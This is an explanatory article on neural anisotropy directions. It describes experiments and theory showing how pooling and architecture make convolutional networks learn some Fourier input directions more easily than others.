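# Neural anisotropy directions: why convolutional networks learn some input directions more easily than others

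## Background: convolutional networks, input directions and the Fourier basis

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images, or other data laid out on a grid, by sliding small learned filters across them. These networks were used to recognize handwritten characters in the 1990s, and they became the standard tool of computer vision after one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Transformers, another type of neural network, have since replaced them for some of these tasks.

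The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of a network architecture are a set of perpendicular directions in the space of all possible images, ranked from those along which the architecture most easily learns to tell two classes apart to those along which it learns worst. A system is anisotropic if it treats some directions differently from others. The term comes from *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, which Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) extends the idea from classifiers to networks that generate data.

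The paper starts with two classes of images that differ in a single feature, so clearly that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, labels new images without error. A large modern convolutional network trained on the same images also succeeds for some choices of that feature, but for others it fits the training images and fails on new ones. The paper tries to explain why the choice matters.

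### Images as vectors, features as directions

A grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 1,024 numbers. Listing them row by row turns the image into a vector, a step that Dumoulin and Visin (2016) call flattening in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. The image is then a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel.

An input direction is a unit vector in that space, a list of 1,024 numbers whose squares add up to one. The amount of a direction u in an image x is the inner product u · x, which is calculated by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the products. If every entry of u is 1/32, then u · x is 32 times the average brightness of the image, so the feature along this direction is overall brightness. If u has a 1 at one pixel and zeros everywhere else, u · x is the value of that pixel. In the work on NADs, a feature is the amount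 of an image that lies along some direction. An ear or a wheel is a feature in a looser sense, since no fixed set of pixel weights will pick out an ear wherever it appears in the image.

Two classes are linearly separable if there is a direction u and a threshold b such that u · x is greater than b for every image x in one class and less than b for every image x in the other. The flat surface u · x = b then divides the two classes. Logistic regression looks for such a direction by learning one weight per pixel.

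### The layers of a convolutional network

A neural network passes the input vector through a series of layers. Most layers compute weighted sums of their inputs and then apply a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a separate weight for each input-output pair. The layer's structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbors, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change how hard the task is for a fully connected network.

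A convolutional layer keeps the image's pixels in their two-dimensional grid. It slides a small square of weights, the kernel, across the image, and at each position it multiplies the kernel by the patch underneath and adds up the results. Dumoulin and Visin work through a 3×3 kernel on a 4×4 image, which fits in four positions and gives four outputs. A fully connected layer from 16 pixels to four outputs would have 64 weights. The convolution has nine and reuses them at every position, so it is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which 28 of the 64 weights are zero and the other 36 form nine groups of four equal weights.

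Several other parts come up repeatedly in the study of directional bias:

- **Stride** is the distance the kernel moves between positions. A stride of two gives the same result as moving one pixel at a time and then throwing away every second output along each axis, which makes it a form of subsampling.
- **Pooling** slides a window over a layer's output and replaces each patch with its average or its maximum, usually with a stride above one, so that the output shrinks.
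- **Padding** adds a border, normally of zeros, around the image. Without it every convolution trims the edges. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has an example in which ten layers of 5×5 kernels cut a 240×240 image down to 200×200 and lose about 30% of its area.
- **Skip connections** add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which gives the signal a path around the block.
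- **Batch normalization** rescales the values inside a network to a common mean and spread, computed over the batch of examples in use, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

The output width of a convolutional layer is ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where i is the input width in pixels, p is the number of pixels of padding on each side, k is the kernel width and s is the stride. For example, a 3×3 kernel with one pixel of padding on each side and a stride of two turns a 32-pixel row into 16 values.

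### Generalization, memorization and inductive bias

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce errors on a set of labeled examples. A network generalizes if it also classifies new examples correctly, and memorizes if it fits the training examples without learning anything that helps it classify new ones.

High accuracy on the training set does not show whether a network has learned a general pattern or memorized its examples. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the true labels of an image collection with random ones and found that standard convolutional networks still fitted them easily. Accuracy on new images was no better than chance, because the random labels had no relation to the images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained groups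 of 20 convolutional networks, each from different random starting weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. On unseen images, networks trained with the true labels largely agreed with one another. Those trained with the same random labels agreed on the training images but grew more confident while disagreeing more on unseen ones, so the label a memorizing network gave to a new photograph depended on its starting weights.

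Many different sets of weights can fit the same training examples perfectly. The inductive bias of the learning method determines which of them training reaches. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes two forms of inductive bias. A restriction bias rules out some solutions entirely. His standard example is convolution, which removes some weights from a fully connected network and forces others to be equal. A soft bias favors some solutions without ruling any out. Wilson gives the example of fitting a high-degree polynomial to points on a straight line. Countless wiggly curves pass through the points, but a penalty that grows with the degree of each term leads to the straight line.

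The directional inductive bias of an architecture is its tendency to learn features along some input directions more easily than along others. Even if a network can learn features along every direction, slower or less reliable learning along some of them is enough to affect which solution training finds when several fit the training examples equally well.

### The input gradient

Write f(x) for the single number that a two-class network computes from an image x, with the sign of f(x) deciding the class. The input gradient ∇f(x) is a vector of 1,024 slopes, one per pixel, each measuring how fast f changes as that pixel gets brighter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compute it in the most literal way: raise one pixel by a step h, lower it by the same step, divide the difference between the two outputs by 2h, and go on to the next pixel. (Training relies on a different gradient, which measures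 how the error changes with the weights.)

The input gradient gives the slope of the output along any direction. Moving a short distance h along a unit vector v changes the output by roughly h times v · ∇f(x). A network whose input gradient has almost no component along v will hardly respond to differences along v. For logistic regression, the input gradient of the score is the vector of learned weights, which is the same for every image.

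An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the network's prediction. The input gradient is the natural guide for choosing one because, where f is close to linear, a change of a given length moves the output most when it points along the gradient or directly against it.

### The Fourier basis

There are infinitely many input directions, so no one can test a network along all of them. A basis reduces the number to 1,024 perpendicular unit vectors whose weighted sums can produce any image. Single pixels form one such basis. The Fourier basis consists of waves, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose it because it represents the features of standard image datasets well.

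For example, across a row of eight pixels numbered n = 0 to 7, the wave cos(2πkn/8) completes k full cycles, and k is its frequency.

| Pixel n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency, k = 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| High frequency, k = 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The k = 1 pattern fades from light to dark and back, and the k = 4 pattern switches between light and dark at every pixel. The two are perpendicular because multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Dividing the k = 1 pattern by 2 and the k = 4 pattern by √8 brings each to length one.

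Cosines alone are not enough, because each one peaks at pixel 0. The sine of frequency 1 is the same wave as the cosine moved two pixels to the right, and weighted sums of the two can place the wave at any position. The basis therefore includes both a cosine and a sine at each frequency except k = 0 and k = 4, where the sine is zero at every pixel (*DFT Basis Functions*, part of an online guide to signal processing). That leaves five cosines and three sines for eight pixels. Frequencies above 4 add no new patterns. For example, the cosine with k = 5 takes the same values on eight pixels as the one with k = 3. For rows of odd length L, Ozgur (2025) shows in *Fourier Analysis and Spectral Representation of Signals* that the basis consists of one constant and (L − 1)/2 pairs, which again makes as many patterns as pixels.

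On a 32×32 image, a wave has two frequencies, the number of cycles across and the number down. It looks like a set of stripes, which are vertical if the brightness changes only across the image, horizontal if it changes only downward, and slanted otherwise. The Fourier directions are the 1,024 waves, 514 cosines and 510 sines, each scaled to length one.

A frequency map arranges these waves in a square of 32×32 cells. The center cell stands for zero frequency, the average brightness. Frequency across the image increases to the left and right of the center, and frequency down the image increases above and below it, so the fastest patterns are at the corners. Opposite cells, at equal distances on either side of the center, stand for the same frequency. In an example on the University of Edinburgh's *Fourier Transform* page, the map of an image with upright stripes two pixels wide has only three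 bright points, one at the center and the others halfway to the left and right edges. The outer points are halfway because the fastest possible pattern has stripes one pixel wide. In a 32×32 map they would be eight cells from the center. Photographs have most of their strength near the center, as Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* when they averaged the maps of the CIFAR-10 validation images.

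The same square can display other quantities. In the maps of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the color of a cell shows the test accuracy of a network trained on images whose two classes differ only along that cell's direction. Their main maps cover the cosines, with mirror images filling the rest of the square, and the sines gave similar results. Yin and colleagues use the same layout to show the error rate of an already trained network when the cell's wave is added to its test images. A map of what a network can learn need not look like a map of what disturbs it after training.

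### Why failure on an easy task is informative

When a network does badly on photographs, the cause is hard to isolate. The network may have too few weights or training examples, or the boundary between the classes may have a complicated shape. Photographs also contain many useful features, and nobody has a full list of them. If two classes instead differ along one known direction v, with random noise of equal strength in every other direction, a flat boundary is enough to separate them, and its position is known in advance.

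Replacing v with another direction only rotates the whole collection of images. The distances between images, the strength of the signal, the amount of noise and the number of examples stay the same. A method that is unaffected by rotation must therefore do equally well, on average, for every direction. Logistic regression is such a method. So is a fully connected network whose starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, because rotating the inputs is equivalent to swapping one random draw of first-layer weights for another equally likely one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units each, and it learned every direction they tested. So if a convolutional network succeeds along one direction and fails along another, the reason must be its architecture and how training acts on that architecture.

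The experiments with random labels could not have shown this, because a network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. Here a rule that generalizes exists and logistic regression finds it, but the convolutional network learns something else that fits the training set equally well. Most of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' results concern data that a classifier can separate completely, with no wrong labels. They leave open what happens when classes overlap or some labels are wrong.

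## The single-direction experiment: linearly separable data that convolutional networks fail to learn

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built each of their datasets around one discriminative direction v, the direction along which the two classes differ. They call the resulting distribution D(v). An image x with label y from D(v) has the form

x = εyv + w

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ε sets the strength of the signal. The noise w is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v and no component along v. Its covariance matrix is σ²(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. The product v · x therefore equals ε for every image in one class and −ε for every image in the other, so a classifier can separate the classes perfectly by checking the sign of v · x.

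When v is a Fourier direction, the images look like television static with a faint wave in it, and the two classes contain the same wave with light and dark swapped. The main experiment uses ε = 1 and σ = 3. With ε = 1, the wave has norm 1 across 1,024 pixels, so it changes no pixel by more than about 0.044, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of almost 3.

For each direction, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32×32 and grayscale. They trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 128 images, which gives about 1,580 weight updates. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch to reduce the error on that batch. The learning rate fell linearly from a maximum of 0.5, and there was no explicit regularization, meaning no added penalty on large weights. They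 did not tune these settings, and they ask readers to compare directions rather than focus on exact accuracies.

They trained a separate classifier for each direction and repeated this for five types of classifier. One was logistic regression. The other four were convolutional networks:

- LeNet, a small network from the 1990s for reading handwritten characters
- VGG-11, a plain stack of convolutional and pooling layers (the paper's main text says only "VGG", but the code that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues released has the exact version)
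- ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and skip connections
- DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers and passes each layer's output to all the later layers in the same block

### How precisely a classifier must find the direction

The task is easy in the sense that a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, but tilting that boundary even slightly adds a lot of noise to the classifier's output.

Suppose a linear classifier uses a unit vector a at an angle α to v. Then a = cos α · v + sin α · u for some unit vector u perpendicular to v, and its score for an image is

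a · x = εy cos α + sin α (u · w)

The first term has the correct sign, and the second is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ sin α. The classifier is right whenever the noise does not flip the sign of the sum, so its accuracy is Φ(ε / (σ tan α)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z.

| Noise σ (with ε = 1) | Accuracy at 45° from v | Largest angle that gives 95% accuracy |
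|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 50.6° |
| 1 | 84.1% | 31.3° |
| 3 | 63.1% | 11.5° |

An 11.5-degree tolerance is tight in 1,024 dimensions, where a random direction is usually within about two degrees of perpendicular to v.

The obvious way to estimate v is to multiply every training image by its label and take the average. The signal averages to εv, which has length 1. Most of the noise cancels, but with 10,000 images the remaining noise has a typical length of σ√(1,023/10,000), or 0.96. This puts the estimate about 44 degrees off, and a classifier based on it would be right only 64% of the time. This method would need roughly 224,000 images to reach 95% accuracy.

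Logistic regression does much better than that because it keeps adjusting its weights as long as some training images are on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it, and v is the only direction without noise. Its boundary is also flat, and in 1,024 dimensions a flat boundary can memorize arbitrary labels for only about 2,000 images. To fit all 10,000, it has to rely heavily on v, whereas networks with curved boundaries do not.

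Variance does not help in finding v either. At σ = 3, the images have variance 1 along v and 9 along every other direction, so they vary least along v.

### The accuracy maps

Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly whichever wave separated the classes, so its map is uniform. The four convolutional networks each did well in some regions of the frequency map and badly in others, and the regions differed between architectures. DenseNet-121, the deepest of the four, generalized for only a few directions. Accuracy did not simply fall as frequency rose, so a general preference for smooth patterns over fine ones cannot explain the maps. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of a measured accuracy is at most about half a percentage point, far too small to explain these differences.

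VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 reached nearly 100% training accuracy for all directions. Where they failed on the test images, they had memorized the training set by finding a curved boundary that separated its 10,000 images by their noise. LeNet did not always fit its training set, so its low scores may have a different cause, at least in part.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues consider it plausible that, among the solutions that fit the training set, the network first reaches those that use certain frequency directions. The network then generalizes if the real feature lies along one of these directions. Otherwise, it can still reach zero training error by fitting accidental patterns in the noise. Capacity is a less likely explanation, because removing the pooling layers increased the networks' capacity but made their accuracy more even across frequencies.

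### Other noise levels and other directions

Logistic regression generalized perfectly at every noise level. VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 learned all the directions when there was no noise and lost accuracy as σ grew, though ResNet-18 lost slightly less than the other two. The three networks' failures therefore depend on direction and on noise, which supplies accidental patterns that a network can memorize.

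LeNet failed for a few directions even without noise. When σ is zero, every image is a copy of either εv or −εv, and the test set contains the same two images as the training set, so overfitting cannot explain the failure. Either LeNet's layers removed almost all of the difference between the two images, or training was too slow to make use of it.

Since sine waves gave similar results to cosines, the position of the stripes is not what decides whether a network can learn them.

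Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also drew a random set of perpendicular directions and trained two of the convolutional networks on D(v) for each, again with σ = 3. Unlike with the Fourier directions, accuracy was nearly the same for most of them. The two results are consistent because a random direction is a mixture of all 1,024 waves, each with a share of 1/1,024 on average, so the favorable and unfavorable waves largely average out. Testing only random directions would therefore have missed the bias. The experiment needs a basis in which the network learns some directions more easily than others, and the Fourier basis happened to be a good enough guess.

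### Training time and training-set size

The bias also affects how long training takes. At σ = 0.5, the noise is weak and the images vary most along v, yet the number of updates needed to reach a small training loss still differed widely between Fourier directions. Further runs with LeNet and ResNet-18 separated training speed from final accuracy more clearly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose v from each network's NADs, which are directions ranked from most to least preferred. Test accuracy ended near 100% in all cases, but the loss took much longer to fall when v was one of the later NADs.

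More training data can make up for an unfavorable direction. In another experiment at σ = 3, the researchers varied the number of training images for two convolutional networks, again using NADs as the discriminative directions. Both networks needed fewer images when v was near the start of the ranking. With enough images, ResNet-18 generalized perfectly for every direction tested, including those late in its ranking.

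The averaging calculation roughly shows why extra data helps. The part of the average due to noise has a length of about 3 with 1,000 images, 0.96 with 10,000 and 0.3 with 100,000, while the signal stays at 1. If a network starts by fitting noise along the directions it learns most easily, then as the training set grows, fewer of the patterns in that noise hold for the whole set. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain their result similarly, but the calculation is for a linear average and cannot predict how many images a deep network will need.

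The result also limits what we can conclude from the accuracy maps. A dark cell on ResNet-18's map means that 10,000 images and 20 epochs were not enough at that noise level. LeNet's failures without noise are harder to attribute to a shortage of data, because the noiseless dataset has only two distinct images and a larger one would just repeat them.

### Why fully connected networks pass

The rotation argument for fully connected networks depends on gradient descent preserving the symmetry of the random starting weights at every step. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved that gradient descent does this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*

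Let R be a rotation of the image space, a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles. Suppose we train one copy of a network on the images x and a second copy on the rotated images Rx. The first layer starts with the weight matrix W in the first copy and WR⁻¹ in the second, and all later layers start with the same weights in both copies.

1. The first layer of the second copy computes WR⁻¹Rx, which is equal to Wx. All later values are therefore the same in both copies, including the output and the error.
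2. The gradient for the first layer is the error signal δ that reaches that layer, multiplied by the layer's input. This is δxᵀ in the first copy and δ(Rx)ᵀ in the second, and the latter equals δxᵀR⁻¹ because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.
3. After a step of size η, the first copy has the weights W − ηδxᵀ and the second has (W − ηδxᵀ)R⁻¹. They are still related by the same rotation, so the argument applies again at the next step, and at every step after that.
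4. At the end of training, the second copy gives Rx the same label that the first gives x.

The second copy had specially chosen starting weights, but with independent Gaussian draws of equal variance, WR⁻¹ is as likely a start as W.

A rotation that turns v into another direction v′ also turns D(v) into D(v′), so the network's expected accuracy must be the same for both. Individual runs can still differ because they use different random weights and images.

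The proof holds for any depth, any width and any activation function (the nonlinear function applied after each layer's weighted sums). It also covers training with momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next), changing learning rates and an L2 penalty (on the sum of the squared weights). Only the first layer's starting weights need a rotation-symmetric distribution. Uniform random weights, a common software default, do not meet that condition exactly.

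The optimizer also matters. Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent, scale the step for each weight separately, which ties training to the original pixel axes. Shuffling the pixels still makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with either of them, but a general rotation can. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a directional bias in a fully connected network trained with Adam.

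Ng (2004) had already proved the symmetry for logistic regression with an L2 penalty in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Rotating the images and the weights together changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the best weights for the rotated data are the original best weights, rotated. He also stated, without a proof, that the symmetry holds for multilayer networks trained by backpropagation if their starting weights have a spherically symmetric distribution.

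Ng's main point was that a method with this symmetry can need many training examples, because it starts with no preference for the right direction. He proved that for any such method there is a task with one relevant feature that requires a number of training examples at least proportional to the total number of features. In his experiments with 100 training examples, the error of logistic regression with an L2 penalty rose toward 50% as the number of features approached 1,000. The error stayed low with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so favors solutions that use few coordinates. Logistic regression passes the test on D(v) partly because it has about ten training images per dimension. With 100 images it would presumably do badly along every direction.

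Symmetry alone thus guarantees that accuracy is the same in every direction, but not that it is high. Only an experiment can show whether a deep fully connected network does well, so the success of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), is informative. The MLP had three hidden layers and about a million weights, or a hundred per training image in the standard setup, and the noise was at its full level, σ = 3. The experiment used the MLP's own estimated NADs instead of Fourier directions, but this choice should not matter if the symmetry holds. So neither depth nor a surplus of weights is enough to cause the failure.

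The proof fails for a convolutional layer at the step that replaces W with WR⁻¹. A fully connected layer can use any matrix as its weights, but a convolutional layer needs fixed zeros and repeated weights, which a general rotation destroys. Equal treatment of all directions is therefore no longer guaranteed, though the differences need not be large. The networks without pooling were still convolutional, and their accuracy was fairly even across frequencies.

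The lack of symmetry can also be a large advantage. Li and colleagues describe a task with d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, where the label depends on whether the first half of the input has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Any rotation-symmetric method needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d², while a suitable two-layer convolutional network can reach a given accuracy with a number that doesn't depend on d. They also ran a version on color images, where the label indicated which of two color channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. D(v) has no local or repeated structure of this kind unless v itself has it, so it is a poor guide to which type of network is better in general.

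### Curved boundaries and a vision transformer

In the closest later test, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024, *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*) replaced the single direction with a plane. Each class lies on one of two concentric circles in that plane, and all the other dimensions contain Gaussian noise. No flat boundary can separate the circles, so logistic regression can no longer solve the task. A wide enough MLP can learn it in any plane, but ResNet-18 rarely generalized when the plane was random.

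They then chose the planes deliberately, using the input gradients of untrained networks to find the directions that ResNet-18 favors. When both axes of the plane were favored directions, the network found the circular boundary whatever its starting weights. When they replaced one axis with an unfavored direction, the network failed the task because it picked up the signal along only the favored axis and fitted noise from elsewhere in the input.

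A second experiment used real photographs with artificial labels. Movahedi and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images and computed each label from u · x, the amount of the image along a chosen direction u. They used three rules:

- linear, the sign of u · x + b
- quadratic, the sign of (u · x)² + b
- sinusoidal, the sign of sin(u · x) + b, with the images first rescaled to a standard spread

The networks were LeNet, ResNet-18 without batch normalization, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention layers instead of convolutions. Each network was trained until it fitted all its training labels. For all three networks and all three rules, test accuracy tended to be lower for directions further down a ranking computed in advance, and it fell earlier in the ranking when the rule was more complicated. Directional bias can therefore also occur in networks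 without convolutions and with boundaries that are not flat.

These results isolate the effect of the architecture less well than those for D(v), because the ranking also depends on how much the photographs vary along each direction. A feature that barely varies is hard for any classifier to use. Movahedi and colleagues addressed this with a further experiment on data whose variance they had made as even as possible across directions. Their work is not a fully independent replication, since Moosavi-Dezfooli co-wrote both papers and the later experiments build on the earlier code.

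## How pooling makes some frequencies easier to learn than others

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all the pooling layers from their convolutional networks, adjusted the fully connected layers to fit the larger outputs, and again trained on one Fourier direction at a time. Test accuracy became more even across directions and also improved.

This happened even though removing pooling increases capacity. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove a related result in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*. Scattering networks are convolutional networks with fixed filters, and their separation capacity is the largest number of typical points for which a linear classifier on the network's output can produce at least half of all possible two-class labelings. Pooling lowers this capacity if the signal length and the subsampling factor share a divisor greater than 1, or if the averaging window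 completely blocks some frequency.

The experiment shows that pooling matters, but it doesn't show how. Removing pooling also changes the number of weights in the final layers and the resolution at which later filters work. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Pooling can make the signal weak relative to the noise in some directions. It can also preserve the signal but make it slow to learn. They analyze both mechanisms for linear pooling, of which average pooling is the main example.

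### Averaging, subsampling and aliasing

Average pooling is a moving average followed by subsampling, which keeps one value in every S. The two steps affect a wave differently.

The moving average changes a wave's height but not its frequency. In a row of eight pixels, averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbor multiplies the height of a wave of frequency k by cos(πk/8). Slow waves keep almost all their height because neighboring pixels have similar values. The fastest wave (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) disappears because every pair averages to zero.

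Subsampling makes different frequencies look the same, which is called aliasing. At pixels 0, 2, 4 and 6, the cosines of frequency 1 and frequency 3 both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0. If we keep only the even pixels, no later layer can distinguish the two waves.

For a row of D pixels and M = D/S outputs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues combine both steps in one equation:

ẑ[t] = (1/√S) · Σₖ m̂[kM + t] · x̂[kM + t], with k running from 0 to S − 1

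Here x̂ and ẑ are the Fourier coefficients of the input and the output, and m̂ is the factor by which the moving average multiplies each frequency. Each output coefficient is a sum of S input coefficients whose indices are M apart. The indices run from 0 to D − 1, and for real signals index D − k represents the same frequency as index k. With eight pixels and S = 2, output coefficient 1 therefore mixes input coefficients 1 and 5, which correspond to frequencies 1 and 3.

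### A worked example with eight samples

Suppose the two classes differ along the cosine of frequency 1, with ε = σ = 1, and a pooling layer averages pairs of pixels with S = 2. The best possible accuracy after pooling follows from the aliasing equation in four steps.

1. The signal has length 1 before pooling. The average multiplies it by cos(22.5°) = 0.924, and the factor 1/√2 from subsampling reduces it to 0.653.
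2. The noise at frequency 3 lands on the same output frequency. It has a cosine part and a sine part, each with standard deviation 1. The average multiplies both by cos(67.5°) = 0.383, and subsampling reduces them to 0.271. Together they spread evenly over the two dimensions of that output frequency, so the noise along the signal has standard deviation 0.271.
3. There is also noise in the sine of frequency 1, but after pooling it is still perpendicular to the signal, so a classifier can ignore it.
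4. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.653/0.271 = 2.41. Since Φ(2.41) = 0.992, the best possible accuracy is 99.2%.

If the classes differ along frequency 3 instead, the two waves swap roles. The signal is now 0.271 and the noise is 0.653, so the ratio is 0.41 and the best accuracy is 66.1%. At frequency 4, averaging removes the signal, so no classifier can do better than chance.

| Frequency of the signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
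|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor from the moving average | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Source of the noise that merges with it | 4 | 3 | 2 (the other wave of the pair) | 1 | 0 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | no noise | 2.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Best accuracy after pooling | 100% | 99.2% | 84.1% | 66.1% | 50% |

The formula for a tilted boundary, Φ(ε / (σ tan α)), gives the same numbers. A linear classifier that receives only the pair averages must give both pixels of a pair the same weight. The closest such weights to a wave of frequency k are at an angle α of 22.5k degrees to it. For frequency 1, 1/tan(22.5°) is 2.41.

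At σ = 3, the noise level of the main experiment, accuracy would fall to 79% for frequency 1 and 55% for frequency 3. Without noise, every frequency except 4 would reach 100%. This roughly fits the success of VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on noiseless data.

### The general formula

The same steps work for other windows and subsampling factors. For a signal at frequency ℓ, the ratio is

ε |m̂[ℓ]| / (σ √(Σₖ |m̂[ℓ + kM]|²)), with k running from 1 to S − 1

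and the best accuracy is Φ of this ratio. The numerator contains what the average keeps of the signal, and the denominator contains what it keeps of the frequencies that merge with it. The factor 1/√S cancels because it applies to both. Waves that merge with their own sine or cosine partner are an exception, since their result can also depend on the wave's position.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state this result as Theorem 1, but their constants are inconsistent. The theorem in the main text gives the accuracy as Φ(εγ/(√2σ)), where γ² is S|m̂[ℓ]|² divided by the sum above. The appendix restates it as Φ(εγ/(2σ)), which would give 95.6% instead of 99.2% for frequency 1 in the example. The proof applies the factor 1/√S to the noise but drops it from the signal, which is why an extra S appears in γ². For S = 2, the main-text version happens to agree with the derivation here, but for S = 4 the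 ratio inside Φ is too large by a factor of √2. The theorem's exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but it still shows which frequencies get higher accuracy, because accuracy rises with the same quotient of m̂ terms in every version.

The theorem limits every classifier that receives only the pooled values, however deep it is. But it assumes that pooling acts directly on the image, and real networks have convolutions before the first pooling layer. In the example, a filter that passes frequency 3 and blocks frequency 1 would remove the competing noise before pooling merges the two. The signal would still shrink to 0.271, but without the noise a classifier could separate the classes perfectly. Frequency 4 is the only one that a linear filter couldn't help with, because pooling multiplies it by zero. So for most frequencies, learning depends on whether training finds the right filter.

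### When the information survives but training is slow

To study that question, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use a simplified network that works directly on Fourier coefficients:

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector φ has one trainable weight per frequency and stands for a long stack of convolutional layers. The vector m contains the fixed factors of the moving average, and the matrix A merges frequencies as in the aliasing equation. The vector θ contains the trainable weights of a final fully connected layer. The network is linear in x, but its output depends on products of θ and φ, so training it is not a linear problem.

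The data have a signal εy at a single frequency ℓ and noise of standard deviation σ at every frequency, this time including ℓ. The best solution sets φ[ℓ] = 1/m[ℓ] and all other entries of φ to zero, so no noise from other frequencies mixes with the signal. Its accuracy is Φ(ε/σ) for every ℓ at which m[ℓ] is not zero, so if one of these frequencies is harder to learn than another, lost information cannot be the reason.

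Some frequencies are easier to learn than others because, by the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to φ[ℓ] contains the factor m[ℓ]. When pooling weakens a frequency, it also weakens the training signal for the weight that could amplify that frequency.

Lemma 1 of the paper describes the same effect through curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as a weight changes. The loss is the squared error, and the starting weights are independent Gaussian draws, with standard deviation σ_θ for θ. On average over these draws and the data, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to φ is

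2ε² m²[ℓ] σ_θ² diag(e_ℓ) + 2σ² σ_θ² diag(m²)

where e_ℓ has a one at position ℓ and zeros elsewhere. The first term comes from the signal and affects only one weight. The second comes from the noise and affects every weight, most strongly at the frequencies that pooling passes best. (With A defined as above, both terms should also have a factor 1/S, but it has no effect on their ratio.)

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare the signal's curvature with the largest curvature due to noise:

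ζ(ℓ) = ε² m²[ℓ] / (σ² max(m²))

This ratio matters because gradient descent uses one step size for all weights. Near a minimum, a step of size η multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The error grows if ηλ is above 2, so the direction with the largest curvature limits the step size. Reducing the error along a direction with a tenth of that curvature then takes roughly ten times as many steps.

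In the eight-sample example, m² is 0.854 at frequency 1 and 0.146 at frequency 3. By this estimate, frequency 3 takes nearly six times as long to learn, even though the best solution is equally accurate for both. At σ = 3, ζ is at most 1/9, so noise dominates the curvature at every frequency. The NADs of this model are the waves in order of m².

Lemma 1 describes the average curvature at the start of training, which changes as the weights change. It also averages over the whole data distribution, so it describes learning speed and does not by itself explain memorization. Speed matters for memorization because a network can learn accidental patterns in the noise faster than the true signal if those patterns lie at frequencies with a larger m. Once the network has reduced its training error to zero by fitting these patterns, little is left to drive it to learn the signal.

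### Pooling and the amount of training data

A different line of theory connects pooling to the number of examples a network needs. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021) studies the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network with one convolutional layer. The NTK is a similarity function between inputs that describes how the network's first-order approximation around its starting weights trains. Each image is a row of d pixels that wraps around at the ends, and each pixel is +1 or −1. The layer applies a nonlinear activation, then averages its outputs over windows of ω positions.

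They split the function to be learned into components according to how it changes when the image shifts by one pixel. A function u · x, where u is a wave of frequency j, belongs to component j. Average pooling multiplies the kernel's weight on that component by

κⱼ = 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/ω) cos(2πjk/d), with k running from 1 to ω − 1

A component with a smaller weight needs more training examples. For a moving average over ω pixels, the weight equals ω times |m̂[j]|². With d = 8 and ω = 2, the weights for frequencies 0 to 4 are 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29 and 0, twice the values of m² in the example above. The kernel calculation therefore ranks the frequencies in the same order as the deep linear model, although its network includes a nonlinear activation.

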